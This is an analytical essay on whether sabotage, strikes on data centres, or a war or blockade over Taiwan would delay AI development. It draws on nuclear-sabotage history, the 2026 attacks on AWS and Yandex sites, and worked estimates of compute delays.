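Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam had wanted a bomb since the 1970s and would have pursued one anyway. France never rebuilt the reactor, and ten years later Iraq still had no bomb. But Iraq's failure to build one after that owes much to the Gulf War of 1991, which began because Iraq had invaded Kuwait. Bombing and inspections ended an enrichment programme that, on Braut-Hegghammer's account, was nearing success. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, the Osirak raid might now be the standard example of an attack that backfired.

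States do not always rebuild after an attack. Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. However, Syria had relied on North Korean help, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. It was meant to slow enrichment without a war and to make Iranian engineers blame their own equipment. By the time researchers discovered the worm in 2010, Iran had taken about 1,000 centrifuges out of service. MIRI puts this at only 11% of the centrifuges the worm could have reached.

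In 2012 The New York Times reported American government estimates that the Stuxnet operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Outside experts were more sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), found that Iran's output of enriched uranium had kept growing, and argued that the attack may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its equipment and security. Iran replaced the broken machines and within a few years had many more than before. The disagreement is partly about what Iran would have achieved without the worm, which nobody can observe. Even the American estimate is only of a delay, and it came from a government that had reason to think the operation worthwhile.

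### Iran from June 2025

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States joined the attack, using heavy bombs designed to reach underground plants. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment sites. An early American intelligence assessment, which leaked within days, estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months. The Pentagon soon afterwards estimated the delay at one to two years. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, thought Iran could be enriching again within months.

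Much of the disagreement was about what had survived. Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Afterwards the agency could not say where all of it was, and Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors. The attackers had destroyed a great deal of equipment, but they knew less than before about how close Iran was to a bomb. MAIM would have the same problem, because it relies on states seeing each other's projects, and a state that has just been attacked has a strong reason to hide what is left.

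Nobody can know how long the recovery would have taken, because the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again eight months later. This suggests that neither government thought the first war had solved the problem.

None of these four programmes stopped because its owner feared an attack, which is evidence against the idea that a state that has already invested heavily will stop when sabotage begins. Such threats may still deter some states, since a state that quietly gave up its nuclear programme out of fear would not have been attacked and so would not be among these cases.

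### How an AI project differs from an enrichment plant

An enrichment plant takes years to produce a small amount of material that fits in a few trucks, whereas a company can copy a model in hours after training it for months in a data centre. Iran could lose track of its uranium or lose it to a bomb, but a company with copies of a model in several countries would still have it if an attacker destroyed the building where it was trained. Copying can also help the attacker, since, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, a state that has fallen behind could steal the leader's model. One reader who defended MAIM counted such theft as sabotage because it reduces the leader's advantage without destroying anything.

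A model is of limited use without chips to run it, and AI research needs far more chips than a bomb programme needs centrifuges. Companies can spread their chips over many sites, as Iraq spread its enrichment work after 1981. But this makes training harder to organise, and satellites can still see the power supply and cooling that each large site needs. A state could hide a small AI project more easily than a small enrichment plant, but it would have more trouble hiding an AI project large enough to lead the race.

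The chips can also be replaced as long as factories keep making them. The table assumes that a country's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent worldwide rate, and that new chips keep arriving as planned after an attack. The first row uses MIRI's figure for Stuxnet.

| Share of chips lost | Delay at once | Delay a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.5 months | Under 1 month |
| 50% | 9 months | 3 months |
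| 90% | 30 months | 6 months |

An attack on data centres would therefore lose much of its effect within a year, unless the attacker repeated it or cut off the supply of new chips. This supports MIRI's suggestion that a workable version of MAIM would set its limits earlier, when advanced chips are made or when large numbers of them are gathered in one place. Those stages are easier to monitor than a model's abilities. But such limits would hold back AI in general, and most of the factories that make advanced chips are in Taiwan.

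Short delays could still matter more in AI than they did for nuclear weapons. Nearly all outside experts think Israel already had nuclear weapons when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, so all it gained was a delay to Iraq's programme. In an AI race, the attacker may be pursuing the same goal as its rival, and in AI 2027 the two sides are at times only two or three months apart. A three-month delay could change which country reaches the goal first.

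The attacker would also face a much more dangerous target than Germany, Iraq or Iran, none of which could retaliate with nuclear weapons or do comparable damage to the attacker's own programme. States have tended to hold back when a target looked more dangerous. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, and Soviet leaders considered it in 1969, when China already had the bomb, but neither country did so. China and the United States could each respond to an attack on their data centres by striking the other's. If both lost the same share of their chips, their order in the race would stay the same, but both would fall behind countries that had stayed out of the fighting.

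## Strikes on data centres in the Gulf and Russia in 2026

Iran and Ukraine both attacked large data centres in 2026, but apparently not to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Iran hit three Amazon data centres during its war with the United States and Israel. Ukraine hit five in Russia after Russia had struck data centres in Ukraine. Some customers in the Gulf and in Russia permanently lost their data, but no leading AI developer lost its main training site.

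### Amazon's losses in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones. A customer who spreads work over several zones can carry on if one fails. AWS opened a region in Bahrain in 2019 and another in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 2022.

In early March 2026 Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE and damaged one in Bahrain. A company notice lists damage to the buildings, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting (quoted in Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Drones struck Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again in April (Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*).

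On 15 September AWS told customers that it could not recover some of their data. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), customers lost anything they kept only in one of the three UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region, where the damage covered several zones. News reports often describe this as a loss at two data centres, which somewhat understates it. Most customers had already restarted elsewhere from backups or surviving copies. AWS still intends to replace the equipment but has not said when the services will return.

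Availability zones protect well against accidents because accidents rarely happen in two places at once. If three zones each had a 1% chance of failing in any year and the failures were unrelated, two or more would fail in the same year about once every 3,400 years. But an enemy can attack several zones together. AWS said the damage in Bahrain was more than its multi-zone services are designed to withstand.

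Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the United States helped make these sites targets by using them for military as well as commercial work. According to Cailian Press's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), the Guard also declared in March that organisations in the region with links to 18 American technology companies, including Microsoft, Intel and Oracle, were legitimate targets.

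### Stargate UAE and investment in the Gulf

The largest AI project within Iran's reach is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map of the site.

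By September, Emirati officials were quietly changing the plan for a single campus of 10 square miles, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on six unnamed sources. The first phase would probably stay where it was, with extra protection, but the rest would probably be spread across the country. Officials were also considering air defences, underground buildings and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost or how long they would take. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

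Work on the first phase has continued. In December G42's data centre business announced that builders had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, which it was preparing to bring into service, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. OpenAI has also deepened its ties with the UAE through a series of agreements, and funds in the region may join a financing round of $20–30 billion, according to Lee (2026) in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

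The strikes are therefore better evidence that computing work can move than that investment has moved. AWS customers shifted their work to other regions, but the UAE has mainly responded by rearranging its project within its own borders. Combs (2026) reports in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* that speakers at a forum in June expected the big companies to stay, though the article appeared in an Emirati newspaper. Amazon announced a $6 billion campus in Louisiana in the weeks before its September notice, but the campus was part of a worldwide plan to spend $220 billion in 2026, and Haranas does not link it to the war.

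Cancelling the whole Abu Dhabi campus would slow AI progress worldwide very little. At the first phase's price, the full 5 gigawatts would cost about $150 billion. Spread over five years, that is $30 billion a year, or 3% of the $1 trillion that companies may soon be investing in AI annually. If the world had 3% less compute than planned while its stock was growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 12 days behind. The delay would be shorter if the chips went to data centres elsewhere. The campus may matter more for running models than for developing them, since its backers say it could give fast service to almost half the world's people.

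The strikes have made Gulf data centres more expensive to insure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, an October 2026 article by Connor Martin. Law360's *How Iran War Is Complicating Middle East Data Center Deals* reports that lawyers negotiating these projects are paying closer attention to force majeure clauses, which excuse a company from a contract when something beyond its control prevents it from delivering. But it also finds that the war has not stopped investment.

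Insurers were already struggling with the size of AI projects. Rosanes (2026), in *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates*, reports that up to half the value of the largest campuses may be uninsured. This shortage of insurance leaves owners with more to lose in a war, though war is not its main cause. If a site's equipment lasts five years, war insurance at 2–4% of the site's value a year would add roughly 10–20% to its cost. Epoch AI estimates that an increase of this size would lead companies to cancel some planned data centres. The richest companies could bear the risk themselves, as could a government that wanted the project badly enough.

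### Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centres

Data centres had been targets since the start of the war between Russia and Ukraine, but the attacks of October 2026 caused much more disruption in Russia. They came soon after Russian strikes that interrupted internet access and television broadcasts in Ukraine. Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the dates in the table. Some reports date the attacks on Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, a day earlier because the drones came overnight.

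| Date in October | Place and owner | AI equipment | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sasovo, Yandex | Two supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov | Fire; Yandex suspended operations there |
| 9 | Kaluga, Yandex | No supercomputer | Several parts of the site out of service |
| 11 | Vladimir, Yandex | One supercomputer, Galushkin | Supercomputer out of service |
| 14 | Balakovo, Sberbank | A supercomputer due to start work in 2027 | The bank reported no disruption |
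| 18 | St Petersburg, serving VKontakte | None reported | VKontakte gave few details |

The list is probably incomplete. Vetokhin (2026), in *Восстановление после атак*, describes mass attacks on Russian data centres in November as well as October. Reports also differ on which site was Russia's largest. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* names Kaluga, while KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report, names Balakovo. Martin says Balakovo was still under construction, so its planned size may explain the difference.

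The attacks interrupted banking, online shopping, maps and taxi bookings across Russia, along with Yandex's voice assistant and AI chatbots. Some courts reportedly had to postpone hearings. Yandex had practised for an accident at one of its six data centres, but lost three within four days. Russian law also requires companies to store their data inside the country, whereas Ukraine had copied critical data to servers in allied countries, which limited the harm from Russia's strikes.

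Early estimates of the repair time were long. Radio Svoboda's *Восстановление дата-центров "Яндекса" после атак займёт месяцы* reported that repairs would take months and that replacement equipment could take up to half a year to arrive. Most of the experts the Associated Press cited on 22 October expected repairs to take months, if not years.

Yandex got its services working much sooner than that. By 29 October, three weeks after the first strike, it had restored the main functions of every service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). On 10 November it said it had recovered 97.16% of its cloud customers' data. The other 2.84% was lost because of critical damage to equipment and a lack of backups, Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports. By early December Yandex had restored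 access to 99.99% of files on its consumer storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

The experts may have been right about the buildings. Yandex could have restored its services by running them at other sites, and it has since opened new cloud zones at secret locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. It now makes backups by default.

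### How much did the strikes harm Russian AI?

Mikhail Klimarev, head of an activist group called the Internet Protection Society, told the Associated Press that the attacks had set Russia "far behind in the AI race". The main evidence was that all three of Yandex's supercomputers were in data centres that Ukraine had hit, including Chervonenkis, the most powerful machine that Russia had publicly disclosed. In an article by the news site T-invariant, which Meduza republished as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), four computing specialists said that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. According to the article, fire and smoke had probably harmed all three machines. Cleaning them might take months, and replacing damaged Nvidia chips might take years.

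On 26 October Yandex said that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to more secure locations. They would resume training language models once back online, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). By then the two from Sasovo had been offline for at least part of the 18 days since the first attack. Yandex has reason to play down the damage. But Klimarev and the specialists spoke before the company had given any account of the machines, and T-invariant's article inferred much of the harm from how the buildings worked. If Yandex's statement is accurate, Russia lost weeks or months of training time but kept its scarcest chips.

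Martin agrees with Klimarev that the strikes will probably set Russian AI back, but he expects them to have "minimal effect on the global race" because Russia was already so far behind. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia's A100, a chip launched in 2020. Western sanctions make newer chips hard to buy, and many engineers have left Russia since 2022. The Kaluga site draws 63 megawatts, less than a third of what the first two buildings at the Abu Dhabi campus will provide.

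A university close to the Kremlin put Russia's lag at as much as three to five years, according to Martin, while Sberbank told Reuters that Russian models were up to nine months behind. Sberbank sells one of those models, so it has a reason to give a low figure. The two estimates may also measure different things, because a company with old chips can still narrow the gap by learning from models that others release. On either estimate, Russia is unlikely to build superintelligence first, so the strikes do not change who leads. On the four-grade scale used for scenarios, the strikes would be a driver in a scenario about Russian AI and part of the backdrop in a global one.

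It is also unclear whether AI was the reason for the strikes. Reuters describes them as apparently aimed at Russia's AI ambitions, and the choice of Balakovo, the future site of the country's biggest supercomputer, fits that view. Ukraine says it was responding to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data sites. The choice of Yandex sites does not settle the question, because the buildings with supercomputers also ran services that millions of Russians used, and Kaluga had no supercomputer. Ukraine was also attacking Russian refineries, ports and online retailers at the time, so it would have had reason to hit Yandex even if the company had never trained an AI model.

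### Would the leading AI companies recover as easily?

The leading developers' largest training sites are mostly in the United States, far from both wars. Martin points out that data centres everywhere are large, fixed in place and slow to replace, so distance may be the main reason those sites have been safe. Neither Iran nor Ukraine has tested how well the United States could protect them. The strikes also provide little evidence about deterrence by sabotage, because neither Amazon's Gulf sites nor Yandex was close to building superintelligence.

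The two episodes suggest that recovery depends heavily on what the owner can buy afterwards. Amazon can order new chips and use its data centres on several continents while it waits. Yandex had other sites too, but if it had lost its supercomputers, it would have had to find sellers willing to risk breaking sanctions. An American developer that lost a training site today would be in Amazon's position, although it would have to compete for scarce chips. If a war also stopped production in Taiwan, the developer's position would be closer to Yandex's.

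An AI company that kept copies of its model elsewhere might lose only the work done since the last copy and the time needed to find other chips. The delay would still be serious if the attack hit the company's largest cluster, because few other sites could take over a training run of the same size.

### Had any scenario foreseen the strikes?

None of the scenarios compared earlier describes what happened in 2026, though several contain parts of it. AI 2027 allows for a new war in the Middle East but connects attacks on data centres only with the rivalry between the United States and China.

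Hot War, by Özcan and colleagues, is the closest match to the real attacks. In it, China attacks American data centres because they support American forces. The Revolutionary Guard made a similar claim about Amazon. In both scenarios, a great power competing over advanced AI threatens the data centres. The real attacks came earlier, were carried out by weaker states, and hit companies that were not leading the AI race.

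The strikes have given governments and companies a reason to protect data centres before any race for superintelligence becomes tense, and this could affect later stages of a takeoff. Hendrycks and Khoja doubted that companies could easily put the largest sites underground, but Emirati officials are already considering this for parts of theirs.

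## How a war or blockade over Taiwan would change AI timelines

The strikes in the Gulf and Russia hit data centres, but a war over Taiwan would threaten the world's leading chip factories. It would probably delay AI by months if the factories survived and by years if they did not. The delay would be much shorter if AI was already doing most AI research when the war began.

### Taiwan's share of AI chips

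Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to Invezz's *After Hormuz, is Taiwan the next economic shock* (2026). Fortune (2023) put TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at roughly 92%, so more than two years of factory building elsewhere seem to have barely reduced Taiwan's share. The share is probably at least as high for AI chips. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that TSMC did nearly all leading-edge chipmaking and packaging in Taiwan.

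AI companies also buy much more than chips from Taiwan. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 partners there, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. AI companies that design their own chips still depend on Taiwan. OpenAI, for example, turned to TSMC for its first in-house chip. CNAS (2026) found that American AI companies already could not get enough chips, so they have no surplus to fall back on.

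Factories outside Taiwan make about 10% of advanced chips, according to Invezz. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a forum post that reruns the AI 2027 scenario with an invasion, similarly assumes that American and Chinese factories could supply at most 10% of the pre-invasion world market. TSMC already has a working factory in Arizona and plans a $265 billion complex there with ten factories and two packaging plants, according to *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart, 2026).

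President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by 2029. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the Arizona plants probably won't make a meaningful difference before the AI race reaches a decisive stage, partly because labour and water are scarce.

Estimates of how long it would take to replace Taiwan's output vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a 2022 report's estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. According to Invezz, no country could replace the supply in under five years. The post also cites a discussion in which world microprocessor production falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

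The shortest estimate looks optimistic, since a major upgrade to an existing fab takes about two years even in peacetime. TSMC's suppliers are also clustered around its plants, and Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs* says building a similar network in Arizona could take years, if not decades. But 15 years looks too long, because most of the world's chip factories would survive. An analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware puts Taiwan's share of global chip capacity, including older types of chip, at 22%. Few of the factories elsewhere can make AI chips today, however.

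### The odds of an invasion or a blockade

The prediction market that gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 also gave about a 37% chance of one before 2030. According to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*, traders on Polymarket, who bet real money, put the chance by the end of 2027 at 13% in late July 2026. That is about 9% a year, nearly twice the 5% assumed earlier for wars that would disrupt AI. The 13% figure may be a little high, because betting against an unlikely event ties up money for more than a year for a small profit.

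American officials consider a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 increasingly unlikely, Reuters reported on 1 October 2026 (carried in The Jerusalem Post as *US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, sources say*). An anti-corruption campaign has delayed China's military preparations, and Beijing wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. If Taiwan's ruling party wins a fourth term, one official said, "2028 becomes pretty sporty". In March, American intelligence agencies had said that China had no plan at that point to invade in 2027. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, argues more broadly that many observers overstate the danger of war.

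Odds for a blockade are harder to find. *Taiwan war timelines* interprets the 22% and 37% figures as excluding blockades, and reports that other markets give higher odds for a more limited conflict. China could also do something milder. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, citing the Hoover Institution fellow Eyck Freymann, suggests that China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to resist. AI forecasters need the probability that anything stops chips from leaving Taiwan, which must be at least as high as the probability of an invasion.

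### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year, the rate that *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* gives for world production. A stock of 1 would normally grow by 1.25 in a year, to 2.25. If 80% of the new supply stopped, it would grow by only 0.25, to 1.25.

The delay is the time the stock would normally take to grow from 1.25 to 2.25. In years, that is ln(2.25 ÷ 1.25) ÷ ln(2.25) = 0.72, or about nine months. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5-fold growth gives almost the same answer.

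The next table varies the share of new chips lost and the length of the cut-off. It assumes that every installed chip survives and that the remaining factories expand as planned.

| Share of new chips lost | Six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| 80% | 5 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| 95% | 6 months | 11 months | 21 months |

Even a total cut-off of new chips would delay AI progress by no more than the length of the cut-off, because the world would still have its existing chips. Much of that delay would disappear if production then returned to its planned level. In the one-year example, the delay would be down to about three months a year after supply resumed.

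### What would shorten or lengthen the delay

Better algorithms would make up for some of the missing chips. AI 2027 estimates that about half of AI progress has come from better algorithms and half from more compute. If algorithms kept improving at their usual rate, a nine-month loss of compute would set AI back by a little over four months. The actual delay would probably be between four and nine months, because algorithms would improve more slowly if researchers had fewer chips to test them on.

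Companies could also reallocate some of their existing chips, for example from serving customers to research. A government could also give the leading company its rivals' chips. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* assumes that this would multiply the leader's compute by 2.5. In the worked example, the leader would then have 3.1 times its original compute (1.25 × 2.5), compared with 2.25 times without a war. It would be about five months ahead of schedule, while the field as a whole would be nine months behind. But a government can do this only once, and the leader would fall behind schedule if the shortage lasted.

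Emergency production might help too. The main AI chip designers used only about 11% of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, so factories outside Taiwan could in theory have made nearly that many wafers for them by making nothing else. In practice, the designers would have to adapt their chips to other manufacturers' processes and find somewhere to package them. If emergency production reduced the loss from 80% to 60%, the one-year delay would fall from nine months to six.

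The delay would be longer if the war also stopped the supply of memory. The analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware thinks an invasion of Taiwan would also stop production at South Korean chipmakers, including two of the three main memory makers. If that raised the loss to 95%, a one-year disruption would cause an 11-month delay.

Replacement fabs would need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Ferguson lists the number of advanced lithography machines among the limits on AI progress even in peacetime. If a war destroyed the machines in Taiwan, new fabs everywhere would have to wait for more to be built.

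A war would also frighten investors. BCA Research, an investment research firm, models a 40% fall in American share prices in a full war and a 10% fall in a blockade, according to Invezz's *A $10-trillion reckoning* (2026). Lower share prices might have little effect on AI in the first year, when companies would be short of chips rather than money. They would matter more once chipmakers needed money to build new fabs, although governments would probably help pay.

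### A blockade, a short war and a long one

A blockade could leave Taiwan's fabs intact but unable to run, since they need imported gas and chemicals. Taiwan might keep them running for a while by rationing other businesses' power, as Epoch AI expected it to do in a fuel shortage. AI chips are light and valuable enough to send by air, so China would have to stop flights as well as ships to cut off exports.

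The Institute for Economics and Peace estimates on its website, Vision of Humanity, that in the first year of a blockade China's economy would shrink by about 7%, Taiwan's by nearly 40%, and world output by 2.8%. Both sides would therefore have strong reasons to settle, and Taiwan's chip fabs could restart after a settlement.

A short war could cause a much longer chip shortage than a blockade would, because the fabs could burn in the first week and an early ceasefire would not restore them. Recent wars suggest that China would try to make any invasion swift, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026).

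The fighting is more likely to last if the United States joins. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that closer cooperation on chips could give Washington a greater interest in Taiwan's security, which might discourage China from attacking. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears that it could instead draw the United States into a war with a nuclear power, and argues that protecting fabs would not justify one. Both effects could occur together, making war less likely but larger if it happened.

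In the table below, the blockade stops 80% of new chips for six months, after which production returns to its planned level. In the other rows, factories outside Taiwan keep producing at a constant rate, equal to 20% of the supply the world would have received in the first year, or 5% if the war also cuts off South Korean memory chips.

| Case | Length of shortage | Delay when it ends |
|---|---|---|
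| Blockade, fabs intact | Six months | 5 months, falling to 2 a year later |
| Short war, fabs destroyed, quick replacement | 20 months | 15 months |
| Short war, fabs destroyed, slow replacement | Five years | 4 years |
| Long war that also stops South Korean memory | Five years | 4 years 8 months |

If better algorithms accounted for half of all progress throughout, each delay would be about half as long. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* assumes something close to the slow replacement. Whether the delay is 15 months or four years depends entirely on how fast other companies could replace TSMC, so a better estimate of that would improve these figures more than a better forecast of how long the fighting would last.

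### Would the United States or China gain?

The United States would start with far more chips than China. It would still have TSMC's Arizona fab and whatever Intel could make. It would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. Hart puts China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, one to two generations behind TSMC. China also cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

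China would have less to lose than the United States. Domino Theory, a news site, reported in May 2026 that TSMC made nearly all of America's AI compute in Taiwan, and had made nearly all of China's until recent years. Chinese regulators are now considering whether to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using any foreign chipmakers. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that the United States would have trouble stopping chip production in China without bombing the fabs. China can also generate more electricity and build data centres faster, though neither is much use without chips.

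*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* estimates how an invasion would affect the American lead over China in AI. It keeps AI 2027's theft of an American model and assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute. In its simulation, the United States has an eight-month lead if the invasion happens in November 2026 and a three-month lead if it happens in March 2026. But the simulation cuts the flow of new American chips 12- to 18-fold while Chinese compute keeps growing fivefold a year. These assumptions favour China, since an invasion would also cut off its access to Taiwanese chips.

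A simpler calculation shows why the result depends so much on these assumptions. Suppose that American companies start with ten times as much compute as Chinese ones and that both stocks would normally grow 2.25-fold a year. If the American supply of new chips fell to 20% of normal and China's was unaffected, American companies would still get twice as many new chips as Chinese ones. Their lead would shrink to about 5.6-fold after a year, but China would never overtake them. If the American supply fell to 5% of normal, China would overtake them in about three and a half years, unless its own supply had also fallen by half. The output of a few fabs in Arizona could therefore determine which country had more compute in the long run.

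More compute does not necessarily mean more capable AI, however. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the American lead in AI is generally thought to be a matter of months, and Chinese companies have been accused of training their models on the output of American ones. If the shortage slowed American companies, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

China might also hope to capture the fabs. Ferguson thinks control of TSMC would give China the one crucial thing it lacks. He doubts American and Taiwanese threats to destroy the plants, because he says the plants give the United States an eleven-fold advantage in compute. (The figure is from Anthropic, which was describing the advantage the United States could have if it tightened its export controls.) But it may not be necessary to bomb the plants, since TSMC can reportedly disable its most advanced machines remotely.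 China would also struggle to win the cooperation of TSMC's engineers, who hold much of the company's expertise.

China might gain more from a bargain than from conquest. *Taiwan war timelines* suggests that it could use a blockade, or the seizure of a few outlying islands, to demand looser export controls or access to TSMC's and ASML's technology. An American president who did not expect superintelligence soon might consider that a small concession for peace. China would then get more chips, and the fabs would still be working.

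### Could the war speed AI up?

War might also accelerate AI by bringing in military money and pushing governments to take AGI seriously. *Taiwan war timelines* raises the possibility that leaders would recognise AGI's importance during the conflict and start secret crash programmes. But they might also attack each other's fabs and data centres, which could delay AGI significantly.

The play-money market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* gave only an 18% chance of a speed-up. The answer depends on whether military research would speed up AI more than losing chips would slow it down. One trader argued that the war would probably be too short for military research to outweigh the chip shortage, and that the expectation of an invasion was already speeding up work on drones. If so, some of the speed-up from military research would happen even without a war.

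The market's price is weak evidence. If a war starts, the market's creator plans to resolve it using a separate forecast of when AGI will arrive. The price may therefore reflect how forecasters would react to a war, which could differ from the war's effect on AI. Another trader objected that nobody could know when AGI would have arrived without the war.

In the worked example, a year with 80% fewer new chips leaves the world with 1.8 times less compute than planned. If algorithms and compute normally contribute equally to AI progress, military demand would have to make algorithms improve roughly 70% faster than usual that year to compensate, while researchers had fewer chips to work with than they had expected. A government might manage this by making companies share their best methods, but extra money alone probably would not be enough.

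### If AI already does the research

New chips matter less when progress is very fast. Suppose AI has made research ten times faster, so that a year's progress takes about five weeks. The stock of compute would normally grow by only 8% in that time, so losing most of that growth would make little difference. In the earlier example, losing a year's growth would have caused a nine-month delay.

Existing chips would matter more than new ones, however, because the AI researchers would run on them. Suppose that research speed is proportional to compute and that a takeoff would normally last six months, about as long as in AI 2027. If a war cut the supply of new chips by 80% from the first day, the takeoff would last about seven months. If an attack instead destroyed half of all installed chips and new ones kept arriving, it would last between eight and nine months. An attacker trying to stop a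 takeoff already under way would therefore do better to hit data centres than to blockade Taiwan.

If the shortest current forecasts are right, a war over Taiwan could easily come too late to matter much. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, while the American officials quoted by Reuters think the risk of invasion rises from 2028. But even a small delay could affect who wins a close race, and automated research might not lead to a rapid takeoff. If each new generation of AI needed far more compute than the last, companies would depend on new chips for years after AI took over their research, and a war could still delay superintelligence by years.

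## Whether war speeds up technology overall

Radar advanced quickly during the Second World War, but the fighting contributed little to the development of long-range rockets, and bombs destroyed some of the first computers. Such cases can't settle whether war speeds up technology overall, partly because people mostly remember the technologies it helped. Economists have tried to avoid this problem by comparing large numbers of patents, scientists, industries and factories. Their results suggest that war changes which technologies advance, and where, more reliably than it speeds up technology as a whole.

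### Why famous cases mislead

People who argue that war has benefits usually cite inventions. In a New York Times column quoted by CEPR, an American think tank, the economist Tyler Cowen lists nuclear power, the computer, modern aircraft and the internet. But historians have no record of the inventions that wars prevented, as the engineering magazine IEEE-USA InSight points out.

Suppose a war brings 20 technologies forward by five years each and delays 80 others by two years each. The gains add up to 100 years and the losses to 160, but someone who studied only the 20 would conclude that the war sped up technology overall.

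British television is one of the few wartime losses that are easy to trace, because sets were already on sale before the war. According to *The absence of television* (Bignell, 2024), the BBC began a daily service in 1936. By 1939 the price of the cheapest sets had fallen from about £85 to £30, and about 20,000 sets were in use. The BBC closed the service on 1 September 1939 and did not reopen it for nearly seven years. Meanwhile, its engineers used the London transmitter to jam a German navigation system, and some worked on a navigation system for the Royal Air Force. Wartime electronics may later have made up for some of the delay to television, but a history of radio navigation would include the wartime gains and leave out that delay.

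Crooked Timber's *War and technological progress* (2015) applies the same reasoning to Konrad Zuse's bombed computers. The losses from a war include the work that people would otherwise have done, which nobody can see.

### Military money and new technologies

*Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (Ruttan, 2006) makes a more detailed case using six general-purpose technologies, meaning ones that many industries use: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space technology. In each, military buyers paid for early versions that were too expensive or risky for anyone else, and manufacturers learned to make them better and more cheaply. Boeing, for example, doubted that sales of a jet airliner would cover the cost of developing it. An air force order for a similar tanker aircraft solved the problem, and the airliner became the Boeing 707.

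Ruttan doubts that private companies can replace this support, because a new general-purpose technology usually needs decades of funding and its inventor captures only some of the benefits. But Ruttan gives two counterexamples. Private companies developed electric power, and foundations and mostly civilian agencies paid for the research behind biotechnology.

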